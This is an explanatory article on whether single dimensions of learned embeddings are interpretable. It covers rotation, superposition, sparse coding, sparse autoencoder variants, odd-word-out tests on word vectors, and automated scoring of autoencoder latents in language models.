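# Sparsity and the interpretability of single dimensions in learned embeddings

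## Why a single dimension may or may not mean something

An embedding is the vector of numbers that a trained model uses to represent an input, such as a word, an image, a protein or a voice recording. Each position in the vector is one dimension, and embeddings commonly have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Training sets the numbers, and nobody assigns them meanings. Training also makes the vectors of inputs that the model treats alike point in similar directions, so software can search and sort inputs by comparing their vectors.

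Most of these dimensions are unreadable. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) examined GloVe and word2vec, two widely used sets of 300-dimensional word vectors. For a given word, they found the dimensions with the largest absolute values and listed the other words with extreme values there. One of the leading GloVe dimensions for "mathematics" had "kashmir", "algorithms", "heat" and "computational" at its top, and it was also a leading dimension for "remote". On a leading word2vec dimension for "mathematics", the words with extreme values included "ore", "greens", "badminton", "hymns" and "clay".

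Subramanian and colleagues count a dimension as interpretable when its top words form a coherent group, so that a person can name the concept. The same standard works for images or sounds. It is fairly lenient because it depends only on the extreme end of a dimension. A stricter standard is that the dimension be monosemantic, meaning that it responds to only one concept. A dimension that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic.

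A vector can be very informative even when its individual dimensions are uninterpretable. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives a usable gender direction, but that direction runs across many dimensions. A classifier that takes a weighted sum of all 300 numbers in a vector may detect gender accurately even if no single number tracks it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the claim that some decoder can read a property off the vector from the stronger claim that someone has identified the direction that carries it. A claim about one dimension is stronger still, because it requires the direction to lie along an axis.

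### Rotation

Many training objectives depend on embeddings only through dot products (multiply matching coordinates and add up) or through lengths, distances and angles, all of which follow from dot products. Apply the same rotation Q to every vector and none of these change:

(Qx)·(Qy) = xᵀQᵀQy = x·y

because QᵀQ is the identity for any rotation. Every coordinate is different and the objective has the same value, so nothing in training singles out one set of axes.

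A made-up embedding with two dimensions shows how rotation can make single dimensions hard to interpret. Suppose the first dimension records whether a thing is an animal and the second whether it is large. Then a cat is (1, 0), a bus is (0, 1) and a whale is (1, 1). After a 45-degree rotation, the cat is (0.71, 0.71), the bus is (−0.71, 0.71) and the whale is (0, 1.41). The dot products don't change, so cat and whale still have a dot product of 1, and cat and bus still have 0. But the second dimension is now high for all three, and the first has the cat at one end, the bus at the other and the whale in the middle. Few people would guess "animal" and "large" from these new dimensions, though rotating back restores the originals exactly.

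Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that if you apply a random invertible linear map to a word embedding and the inverse map to the weights that follow, the model computes the same outputs from entirely different coordinates. This fits with *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure* (Şenel, Utlu and Şahinuç, 2018), which describes word vectors as meaningful only relative to each other.

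The argument also applies to one way of scoring interpretability. *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) scores a dimension by multiplying the two values of each pair of words on that dimension by each other and by the dot product of their full vectors, then adding up the results over all pairs. A dimension scores higher when similar words share large values on it. Summed over all dimensions, the score equals the sum of squared dot products between words, which no rotation can change. A rotation can therefore raise the scores of the first few dimensions only by lowering the total for the rest. This limit applies to scores of that form, but a rotation could raise or lower the average result of a test in which people look at the top five words of each dimension.

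### What makes some axes special

Real networks often contain operations that act on each coordinate separately, and these break the symmetry. The most common is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It leaves the original cat, bus and whale unchanged, but it turns the rotated bus from (−0.71, 0.71) into (0, 0.71), which points the same way as the rotated whale. The choice of axes therefore affects what the network can compute. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis, and they use the word "neuron" only for a dimension of a privileged basis. They include the layers of image networks and the inner layers of transformers, but not word embeddings or the transformer's residual stream, which is the running vector to which each layer adds its output. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with the axes but doesn't guarantee it, and many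 neurons are polysemantic.

A sparsity penalty acts on the axes much more directly. It usually uses the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values. The vector (1, 0) has length 1 and L1 norm 1. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which still has length 1 but has an L1 norm of 1.41. In d dimensions, the L1 norm of a unit vector can be as large as √d. A penalty on squared values would not favor any particular axes, because the sum of squares is the squared length, which rotation preserves. When an objective is otherwise unaffected by rotation, adding an L1 term favors axes on which the vectors have few values far from zero.

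Whether the axes that sparsity favors are also the meaningful ones depends on the data. The cat and the bus each have a penalty of 1 on the original axes and 1.41 on the rotated ones. The whale, being both large and an animal, has a penalty of 2 on the original axes and 1.41 on the rotated ones. With c cats, b buses and w whales, the original, readable axes have the lower total penalty only when w is less than 0.71(c + b). Sparsity therefore recovers "animal" and "large" if the two seldom occur together, but favors axes that mix them if they usually do. Every method that relies on sparsity to find meaningful dimensions assumes that the underlying concepts seldom occur together.

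### Superposition

Undoing a rotation can at best give each dimension one concept, so a 300-dimensional vector would have at most 300 concepts. The superposition hypothesis holds that models store more features (properties of the input that the model represents) than they have dimensions, by using directions that overlap. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) states that in a simple model, the represented features can all be perpendicular only if there are no more of them than dimensions, just as a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. Shi and colleagues accordingly define superposition by overlapping directions whose values a decoder can still recover. An embedding with perpendicular features that have been rotated by 45 degrees doesn't meet this definition, even if its neurons look polysemantic, because the features still don't overlap.

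Features can share a dimension with little loss if they are rarely present together and a nonlinearity discards the interference, but the loss would be severe for features that often occur together. Shi and colleagues show this with two features in one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The model stores only the difference h = f₁ − f₂, and estimates the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both estimates are correct unless both features are present, which happens with probability p². This recovers a share 1 − p/(1−p) of each feature's variance, which is 75 per cent when p is 0.2 and 99 per cent when p is 0.01. A purely linear readout recovers at most half for any p, because it can't discard the interference.

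Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. High-dimensional spaces have even more room for features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

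These are toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much generalises to real ones. There is less direct evidence from trained models than the idea's popularity might suggest. Shi and colleagues describe a study of the Pythia language models in which neurons in early layers responded to several unrelated word sequences, while a sum of three neurons separated one compound word from the rest almost perfectly. The researchers who ran the study interpreted this as superposition, but they did not try to show that there were more features than neurons.

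If the hypothesis is right, there are more features than dimensions, so no rotation can give every feature its own dimension. The remedy is to represent each embedding as a longer list of numbers, one for each direction in an overcomplete dictionary, which has more directions than the embedding has dimensions.

### Sparse coding

Sparse coding writes each embedding x as a weighted sum of dictionary directions, x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, with most of the weights at zero. An overcomplete dictionary allows infinitely many such sums, and sparsity is what chooses between them. Suppose the toy dictionary holds "animal" (1, 0), "large" (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). The whale is then either one unit of "animal" plus one of "large", or 1.41 units of the diagonal. In its common form the method minimises, summed over all inputs,

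‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the columns of D are the dictionary directions, held to a fixed length, and λ sets the price of sparsity against accuracy. The optimisation alternates. With D fixed, it solves for the best weights z for each input separately, and then it adjusts D to reduce the average error.

The method comes from neuroscience. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) wanted to explain why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to short edges at particular positions and angles. They fitted 192 basis functions to 16 by 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenery, optimising only for accurate reconstruction and sparse coefficients. The resulting functions were localised, oriented edge detectors much like the cells. Principal components analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance,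 does not produce such detectors. Sparse coding also recovered the true components of artificial images built from known sparse parts, including non-perpendicular ones. In a follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) examined the case where code elements outnumber the effective dimensions of the input.

### The sparse autoencoder

Solving an optimisation problem for every input is slow. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trains a small network to produce the weights in one pass:

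encoder: z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

Each entry of z is a latent, and each latent has its own column of W_dec, its dictionary direction. The function σ sets most latents to zero, and S is a sparsity penalty, which some designs omit. According to Shi and colleagues, optimisation can in theory recover sparse features from a space whose width grows roughly in line with the number of features present at once, whereas a single linear readout that works for every combination of features needs a width that grows nearly with the square of that number. An SAE's encoder, a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, is faster than optimisation, and the width it needs falls somewhere between the two. One defence of such a simple encoder is that a network's own layers are built from the same operations, so a feature that only optimisation can extract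 may be one that the network cannot use. Its proponents did not test this argument.

Two numbers describe how well an SAE does its formal job. L0 is the average number of latents active for one input. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the embeddings that the reconstruction reproduces:

1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average embedding. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. At a given dictionary size, improving either number usually worsens the other.

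The original recipe takes σ to be the ReLU and S to be the L1 norm. This penalises the sum of the activations rather than the number of active latents, which is what matters. The result is shrinkage. For a single latent with a unit-length direction and a true magnitude a, minimising (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2, so the latent comes out too small on every input where it is active. The penalty also has a loophole, described in *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024). Halving the encoder's outputs and doubling the decoder's directions halves the L1 norm without changing the reconstruction or which latents are active. Trainers usually prevent this by holding every dictionary direction to length 1.

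TopK keeps the k largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. The trainer sets L0 directly by choosing k, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty and consists only of reconstruction error. In the OpenAI paper *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) brought this older idea to large language models and found that it gave a better trade-off between L0 and reconstruction than ReLU with an L1 penalty.

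We can apply TopK to the toy dictionary by hand. Suppose the encoder takes plain dot products with "animal", "large" and the diagonal, with no biases, and the input is an elephant at (1, 0.9). The three latents are then 1, 0.9 and 1.34. With k = 1, TopK keeps only the diagonal, and the reconstruction is 1.34 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0.95, 0.95). Its squared error is only 0.005, compared with the elephant's squared length of 1.81, yet the "animal" latent is zero for an elephant. With k = 2, TopK keeps the diagonal and "animal", which sum to (1.95, 0.95). The squared error rises to 0.905 because the two directions overlap and the encoder counts their common part twice. Sparse coding with the same two directions would solve for their weights, giving 1.27 for the diagonal and 0.1 for "animal", with no error. Training an SAE reduces this double counting by adjusting the encoder, but the same encoder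 has to work for all inputs.

BatchTopK loosens TopK's sparsity constraint by applying it to a whole batch rather than to each input. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) keep the n × k largest activations in a batch of n inputs and zero the rest. Inputs still use k latents on average, but a complicated input can use more than a simple one. In their runs on language models, some inputs used a single latent and others more than 80. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference in terms of constrained optimisation: TopK has a separate sparsity penalty weight for each input, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. After training, a fixed global threshold replaces the batch rule so that an input's latents do not depend on the other inputs in its batch, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains.

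JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold θ. Values below θ become zero, and values above it stay unchanged. Suppose a latent has a value of 0.9 when its feature is present and 0.3 when it is absent. A plain ReLU lets the false 0.3 through. Lowering the bias by 0.5 removes it but also reduces the true value to 0.4, while a threshold of 0.5 removes the 0.3 and keeps the 0.9. Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalise L0, the number of active latents, and not the size of their activations. L0 has no useful gradient for training, so they estimate one from inputs that fall close to the threshold. The drawback is that a trainer cannot set L0 directly and has to search for the penalty weight λ that produces the desired L0.

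All these variants aim at better reconstruction for a given L0, and that is mostly what their inventors showed. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda did not assess human interpretability but expected it to be comparable to TopK's because the designs are so similar. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found randomly chosen latents from JumpReLU, TopK and a third design about equally interpretable. A gain in explained variance does not necessarily make latents more meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving every possible embedding its own latent, but would reveal no structure. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs of realistic size on data built from known features and found that most designs missed nearly all of the features despite good reconstructions.

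Unlike the others, the Matryoshka SAE is designed to influence which concepts get a latent. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) start from the problem in the elephant example. Using one latent for "large animal" is sparser than using two, so a sparsity objective rewards composites. Similarly, if the dictionary has latents for both "punctuation" and "comma", representing a comma takes two latents, or only one if the "punctuation" latent doesn't activate on commas. When the dictionary is large enough, a general concept may be split entirely into specific ones (feature splitting), or it may keep its latent but have that latent fail to activate on cases that specific latents cover (feature absorption).

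Matryoshka SAEs address this problem by ordering the latents and requiring the early ones to reconstruct the input alone. The loss adds up the errors from, say, the first 100 latents, the first 1,000 and the full set. If the first group in the toy case contains "animal" and "large", an elephant that activates only the diagonal latent leaves that group with an error of 1.81. Activating "animal" and "large" instead reduces the error to zero for both that group and the full set. On synthetic data with a known hierarchy of features, the Matryoshka SAE's general latents stayed active whenever a specific one was active, whereas an ordinary SAE's turned off. The researcher has to assume a hierarchy, though, and this helps only where concepts are in fact nested.

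In nearly all wide SAEs, many latents stop activating altogether. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They found that up to 90 per cent of latents were dead without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7 per cent in an SAE with 16 million latents by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed.

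*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces dead latents to embeddings whose average is large compared with the differences between inputs. Each latent's value is then mostly a constant, so TopK selects the same latents every time. In the limit, a fraction 1 − k/n of the n latents is dead, or 99.2 per cent when 64 of 8,192 are active. The number of latents in a dictionary is therefore a poor guide to how many concepts it could hold.

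### Other routes to readable dimensions

Sparsity usually comes with other changes to the embedding. The latents of every SAE described above are zero or positive (almost always so for TopK, even without a ReLU), and non-negativity may by itself make dimensions easier to read. A signed dimension can have unrelated things at its positive and negative ends, like the cat and the bus after the rotation. Subramanian and colleagues defend non-negativity on psychological grounds. They argue that people asked to describe a thing list a few properties it has, and would not describe Pittsburgh by its lack of a Statue of Liberty. Their method turns 300 signed dimensions into 1,000 sparse ones with values between 0 and 1. Because it changes sparsity, sign and width together, a comparison with the original vectors cannot show which change is responsible for any gain in interpretability.

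Orthogonality is another candidate. Perpendicular directions avoid the double counting in the elephant example, and each weight is a plain dot product, but there can be no more directions than dimensions. Researchers have compared orthogonality with sparsity on embeddings of speakers' voices.

Although rotation can make single dimensions hard to interpret, a well-chosen rotation can make them easier to interpret. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes a method by Park and colleagues that searches a family of rotations for one that leaves only a few large values in each row or column of the embedding matrix. *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings* (2019) also uses rotation to look for interpretable dimensions. Both methods preserve all the information and the number of dimensions, so rotation is a useful control for SAEs. If a rotated embedding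 is as interpretable as an SAE's latents, the SAE's extra width and loss of detail were unnecessary. Park's criterion mildly favors sparsity, however, so that method's success would still be partly due to sparsity.

Finally, a trainer can assign a meaning to a dimension. Şenel and colleagues add a term to the word-vector training objective that pushes words related to a chosen concept towards large values on a chosen dimension. That dimension is interpretable because someone chose its meaning beforehand, so its interpretability is not evidence of how the model would have organised the words without the extra term.

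## Word vectors and the odd-word-out test

Whether a dimension's top words form a group that a person can name depends partly on the person. Someone who expects a theme may find one in almost any short list. The intrusion test replaces that opinion with a question that has a right answer. For word vectors it usually runs as follows:

1. The experimenter picks one dimension and ranks the vocabulary by its values there.
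2. The four highest words go on a list.
3. The experimenter adds an intruder, which is a word from the bottom half of the ranking that also sits in the top 10 per cent of some other dimension.
4. A judge sees the five words in random order and picks the one that does not belong.

If the four top words share a theme, the intruder should stand out. Otherwise the judge has to guess, with a 20 per cent chance of being right. The intruder must rank high on another dimension so that judges can't spot it merely because it is rare. One real question consisted of "naval", "industrial", "technological", "marine" and "identity". The intruder is "identity", but finding it takes some thought, and few people could name a theme that the other four share.

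Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, designed the test for topic models, which describe each document as a mixture of themes and each theme as a list of word probabilities. Their version mixed a topic's five top words with an intruder, so guessing would succeed about 17 per cent of the time. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people spot "apple" at once. Eight paid online workers answered each question, and a topic's score was the share of them who found the intruder. Chang and colleagues found that topic models that predicted unseen text better often had less coherent topics.

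In 2012, Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell extended the test to word representations with their non-negative sparse embeddings. According to *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding* (Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot, 2024), they started from a table of how often words occur together, rather than from trained word vectors, and factorised it into 1,000 dimensions with an L1 penalty. Later work on word vectors largely kept the test and the use of many non-negative dimensions, with only a few active for any word.

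### Sparse coding on trained vectors

*Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) applied sparse coding to word vectors that others had already trained. Its objective is the one in the previous section plus a small penalty on the size of the dictionary directions. The method turned 300-dimensional GloVe vectors into 3,000-dimensional ones in which 91 per cent of the values were zero. Researchers call the new vectors SPOWV, for sparse overcomplete word vectors. Faruqui and colleagues chose the width and the sparsity penalty by how well similarities between the new vectors matched people's similarity ratings for pairs of words, and accepted only settings that made at least 90 per cent of values zero.

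The intrusion test used the 25 dimensions with the highest variance from each of four sets of word vectors, which gave 100 questions for the dense vectors and 100 for the sparse ones. Three judges answered every question. Their average accuracy was 57 per cent on the dense vectors and 71 per cent on the sparse ones, and agreement between them rose from 70 to 77 per cent. The detailed results list the 57 and 71 per cent figures as accuracy, although the text of the paper describes the increase as a rise in agreement.

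An accuracy of 57 per cent is surprisingly high for dense vectors, given how unreadable their dimensions look. The choice of dimensions may partly explain this, since the highest-variance dimensions need not be typical. Two of the four sets also had only about 50 dimensions originally. The result is therefore decent evidence that sparse coding helped on the dimensions tested, but weak evidence about a dimension picked at random.

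### SPINE

SPINE, the method of Subramanian and colleagues, is a sparse autoencoder with 1,000 latents. Its loss has three parts:

loss = reconstruction + λ₁ · average sparsity + λ₂ · partial sparsity

The reconstruction loss is the usual squared error, except that the network sees each word vector with random noise added. The average sparsity loss looks at each latent's mean activation ρ over all words and penalises it only when it exceeds a target ρ*, which they set to 0.15:

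average sparsity = Σ max(0, ρ − ρ*)², summed over latents

This doesn't guarantee any zeros. A latent with the value 0.15 for every word in the vocabulary would meet the target exactly while never switching off. The partial sparsity loss closes that loophole by penalising values between 0 and 1:

partial sparsity = Σ z(1 − z), summed over latents and averaged over words

The latent that is always at 0.15 now incurs a penalty of 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13, on every word. A latent that is at 1 for 15 per cent of words and at 0 for the rest has the same mean but incurs no penalty. The activation function has to keep z between 0 and 1, because above 1 the term z(1 − z) becomes negative and training could lower the loss by making activations ever larger. SPINE therefore uses a capped ReLU, which sets negative inputs to 0 and inputs above 1 to 1, and leaves other values unchanged.

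Together, the two sparsity losses depend on how activation is distributed across latents, while an L1 penalty depends only on the total. Suppose two latents have values of 0 or 1. The L1 penalty is the same whether one latent is active for every word and the other for none, or each is active for half the words. Subramanian and colleagues wanted a loss that distinguishes these cases, since a latent that is active for every word can't separate one group of words from the rest.

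The experimenters trained SPINE on GloVe vectors for 15,000 frequent words, and separately on word2vec vectors. For comparison, they ran the SPOWV method on the same vectors, with both methods producing 1,000 dimensions. They drew 300 dimensions at random from each sparse set and used all 300 dimensions of each original set. Three online workers answered each question, for a total of 5,400 answers. The majority answer counted, and if all three workers differed, the experimenters picked one of their answers at random. Precision is the percentage of questions on which the resulting answer was the intruder.

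| Vectors | Precision, from GloVe | Precision, from word2vec | All three agreed, GloVe | All three agreed, word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.97 | 26.08 | 22 | 18 |
| SPOWV | 28.18 | 41.75 | 21 | 28 |
| SPINE | 68.35 | 74.83 | 47 | 48 |

With about 300 questions, guessing would usually score between 15 and 25 per cent, so the original GloVe dimensions do no better than random lists on this test. SPINE's dimensions do clearly much better. Majority voting somewhat raises a good method's score, however. If each worker found the intruder 60 per cent of the time and spread the remaining answers evenly, the majority rule would give a precision of 72 per cent. SPINE's figures are therefore not directly comparable with the average accuracies that Faruqui and colleagues reported.

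It matters whether 57 and 71 per cent are accuracy or agreement, because workers can agree on a wrong answer. On the original GloVe dimensions, all three workers chose the same word on 22 per cent of questions, compared with the 4 per cent expected if they had guessed independently. Yet the majority answer was right hardly more often than chance. Presumably people share ideas about which word in a random list looks odd, such as the only name or the only technical term. Agreement alone is weak evidence that a dimension has a theme.

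### What produced the gain

SPOWV and SPINE are both sparse and both had 1,000 dimensions here, yet SPINE scored 40 points higher when built from GloVe vectors and 33 points higher when built from word2vec. With GloVe, SPOWV beat the dense vectors by only 5 points, a difference that could have come from the choice of dimensions. Sparsity alone therefore doesn't explain SPINE's result. However, Subramanian and colleagues did not tune SPOWV to have the same share of zeros as SPINE, so the comparison doesn't fully control for sparsity.

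It is also unclear which of SPINE's other features matters. Subramanian and colleagues credit the expressiveness of a neural autoencoder. When they removed the partial sparsity loss, the vectors had fewer zeros at a similar reconstruction error, and when they replaced both sparsity losses with an L1 penalty, the latents scored lower on an automatic measure of topic coherence. But they did not have human judges evaluate these variants.

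A more serious problem is that Subramanian and colleagues used that automatic measure to choose SPINE's settings, including the number of latents, the target ρ* and the weights of the losses. They chose the measure because earlier work had found that it correlates with human judgments. It estimates how well the top words of a dimension go together, which is nearly what the intrusion test measures, so SPINE was in effect tuned for the test. SPOWV was not. Apart from width, it kept the settings its designers recommended, which they had tuned for word similarity.

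This weakens the claim that SPINE's design is better than sparse coding, but SPINE's dimensions are no less readable, since the workers did find the intruders. The width may also have hurt SPOWV, whose designers used 3,000 dimensions for these vectors. Subramanian and colleagues found that SPINE became more interpretable with 2,000 latents and less so with 500. They kept 1,000 because wider codes did much worse on practical tasks.

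There is good evidence that sparse coding can do much better. Templeton (2020), in *Word Equations*, used the public SPOWV code to convert FastText, another set of 300-dimensional word vectors, into sparse vectors with 3,000 dimensions. Judges found the intruder 77 per cent of the time with the sparse vectors and 31 per cent with the dense ones. Templeton's questions may have been easier, because they left out capitalised words and did not require the intruder to rank high on another dimension. But the dense vectors scored only 31 per cent under the same procedure, so easier questions can't account for most of the difference.

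Templeton's own method is also sparse coding, but its dictionary is made from the vectors of 3,000 ordinary words and a few grammatical directions, such as one for past tense. Each dimension therefore comes with a label. The method scored 80 per cent when judges didn't see the label and 84 per cent when they did. Its weights can be negative, so the highest-weighted words in a dimension can make sense together without a non-negativity constraint, though the judges weren't asked about the lowest-weighted words.

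These experiments suggest that sparse re-expression can make word dimensions far more readable, and that SPINE's particular losses are not needed for this. They also show that a vector can be sparse and still have mostly unreadable dimensions. Whether the dimensions become readable depends on the width, the settings and perhaps the starting vectors.

### Rotation and word communities

Park and colleagues' rotation method borrows from factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for a few underlying variables behind many measured ones. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017) report in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* that the method was evaluated with a distance ratio computed from the vectors themselves, which is in effect proportional to the score whose total stays the same under any rotation. They caution that such measures may not reflect how people interpret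 the dimensions. Neither Subramanian and colleagues nor Templeton gave rotated vectors to their judges, so we don't know how much of the gain in their experiments required a longer, sparse code.

Şenel and colleagues wanted a test cheaper than hiring judges for every dimension. They assembled 110 categories containing over 6,500 words, mostly from educational word lists, and measured how much the distribution of each category's words on a dimension differed from that of the rest of the vocabulary. This can detect patterns that the intrusion test would miss. On one GloVe dimension, words about cars averaged −0.08, close to the whole vocabulary's average of −0.04, but their standard deviation was 0.15, compared with 0.35 for the whole vocabulary. The car words cluster near the middle of the dimension, so it carries some information about cars even though they would not dominate a list of its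 top words.

SINr gets readable dimensions from a network in which each word is a node and the links record how often words occur together. An algorithm divides the network into communities of closely linked words, and each community becomes a dimension. A word's value on that dimension depends on the share of its total connection strength that goes to that community. On the 100-million-word British National Corpus, this gave 8,454 dimensions. The method is transparent, but it doesn't show what word2vec or GloVe has learned, because it doesn't use either model's embeddings.

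Prouteau and colleagues compared SINr with SPINE on a large collection of French news. In each task, a judge saw three top words and an intruder, and could pick one word, hesitate between two, or say that all four belonged together. The judges, 19 master's students in language processing, firmly identified the intruder in 36 per cent of tasks for SPINE and 35 per cent for SINr. Including hesitations between the intruder and another word raised these figures to 56 per cent for SPINE and 60 per cent for SINr. Also including tasks where judges said that all four words belonged together raised them to 57 and 62 per cent.

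Prouteau and colleagues unfairly compare SINr's 62 per cent with the 26 per cent that word2vec scored in the SPINE experiment. The 62 per cent includes hesitations and cases where the judge saw no intruder, while the word2vec figure counts only correct choices, in English, from five words. They did not test dense French vectors. The more useful finding is that SPINE's firm success rate in French was about half its rate in English. The extra answer options probably explain some of the drop, and the larger vocabulary may too, since it had 323,000 words where Subramanian and colleagues had used the 17,000 most frequent. SPINE's precision of about 70 per cent is therefore a result for common English words under one set of conditions, not a general property of the method.

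### A readable dimension and a readable vector

Even if every dimension had a clear theme, a word's vector could still be hard to read. SPINE's target allows each dimension a mean activation of 0.15, so if values are near 0 or 1, a typical word could have up to 150 of the 1,000 dimensions active. To read the vector for "internet", someone would have to look through up to 150 lists of top words and work out what they mean together.

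Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué (2023), in *Sparser is better*, make this distinction explicit. They call a vector interpretable if a speaker can make sense of its whole set of active dimensions. They aim for about ten active dimensions per word, a number they take from psychological experiments on how many properties people list for a thing and how many items they can hold in memory. They kept the k largest values in each word's vector and set the rest to zero, with k between 250 and 10. This resembles the TopK rule, but they applied it after training.

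They then checked how well similarities between the cut vectors matched human ratings. The match stayed about as good down to 50 active dimensions, and for SINr it even improved, perhaps because the cut removed noise. At ten dimensions all the methods lost accuracy but kept a good deal of it. Ordinary word2vec vectors, included as a control, also stayed accurate down to 50 of their 300 dimensions. Since word2vec's dimensions are unreadable, staying accurate after the cut isn't evidence of readability and shows only that vectors can work well with few active dimensions.

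An example with 100 active dimensions shows what reading a vector involves. SINr's three strongest dimensions for "mint" have these top words:

- "tbsp", "oregano", "diced", "dijon"
- "Gibson", "gigged", "charvel", "Ibanez"
- "minted", "minting", "hoards", "coinages"

These dimensions are clearly about cooking, guitars and coins. The cooking dimension fits "mint" the herb, and the coin dimension fits "mint" in the sense of coinage. The guitar dimension makes sense only to someone who knows that the corpus contains classified advertisements for instruments in mint condition. A judge could easily pass an intrusion test on it without knowing why it is associated with "mint".

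Guillot and colleagues also argue that an interpretable method should be stable, because small changes in a vector can change how someone interprets it. They trained each method ten times on the same data with the same settings. The correlations with human ratings varied little between runs, with standard deviations of 0.01 or less, but two runs can score the same with quite different vectors. Prouteau and colleagues tested stability more directly by comparing each word's nearest neighbors between runs. Usually more than 80 per cent of the neighbors changed for SPINE, compared with 38 to 50 per cent for word2vec and very few for SINr. Some, but evidently not all, of SPINE's instability comes from the word2vec vectors it is built on. This instability is a serious problem for anyone drawing conclusions from a single SPINE model, even if its dimensions are readable.

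Guillot and colleagues did not ask people to interpret whole vectors, and they leave the design of such a test to future work. Templeton's vectors come fairly close to their goal, with about 20 non-zero entries per word. The one for "carbon" includes 0.79 of "nitrogen", 0.30 of "fossil", 0.13 of "wood" and 0.07 of "greenhouse", which is fairly easy to follow. But making the vectors sparse loses a lot of detail. On analogy questions such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", the original FastText vectors gave the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the dense vectors rebuilt from the sparse ones and 20 per cent for the sparse vectors themselves.

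## Sparse autoencoders on language models

GloVe and word2vec give each word one fixed vector, but a language model computes a vector for every token at every layer. That vector depends on the preceding text, so "mint" gets different vectors in a recipe and in an advertisement for a guitar. Someone judging a latent of an SAE trained on these vectors therefore looks at passages of text instead of a list of words. Each token in a passage is marked with the latent's activation.

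Where the vectors come from affects what a comparison between sparse autoencoder features and single dimensions can show. The residual stream has roughly no privileged basis, so its dimensions are an easy baseline to beat. The neurons in each layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes one token's vector at a time, are a harder baseline because they do form a privileged basis.

### The automated interpretability score

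Human judges can't work through thousands or millions of latents. In 2023, Bills and colleagues introduced an automated score for neurons, in which a language model writes a description of the neuron and then has to predict its activations from that description. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied it to latents in four steps:

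1. They ran the model on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens, recorded the latent's activation on each token, and rescaled the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. They took the 20 fragments with the highest activations, showed five of them to GPT-4 along with the values, and asked it what makes the latent activate.
3. They gave GPT-3.5 the description and ten other fragments without the values, and asked it to predict the activation on each token. Five of these fragments had high activations, and five were random ones in which the latent's activation varied at all.
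4. They computed the correlation between the predicted and actual activations over these 640 tokens. This is the latent's score.

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and 0 means that they are unrelated. For one latent, GPT-4's description was "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", and the score was 0.55. Here is how a score of about that size could arise, using made-up numbers for one short fragment:

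| | We | walked | home | with | the | old | window | cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Actual | 9 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The predictions average 4 and the actual values 2.625. Multiplying each token's two deviations from these averages and summing the products gives 52. The squared deviations sum to 128 for the predictions and 75.9 for the actual values, and the square root of 128 × 75.9 is 98.6. The correlation is 52/98.6, or 0.53. The description roughly fits the values for "We" and "window", but the latent's inactivity on "with", weak activation on "walked" and activation on "home" lower the correlation.

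Cunningham and colleagues list scores for how well a description of each latent predicts its activations. The first five latents in one arbitrarily ordered dictionary score 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. In this small sample, the typical description helps somewhat, and one is worse than useless. The description of the highest-scoring latent lists the number 5 and, at moderate to low activation, personal names and some nouns. This latent sounds polysemantic, but it can still score well because a description that lists two unrelated things can predict activations well.

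### Latents against neurons and other directions

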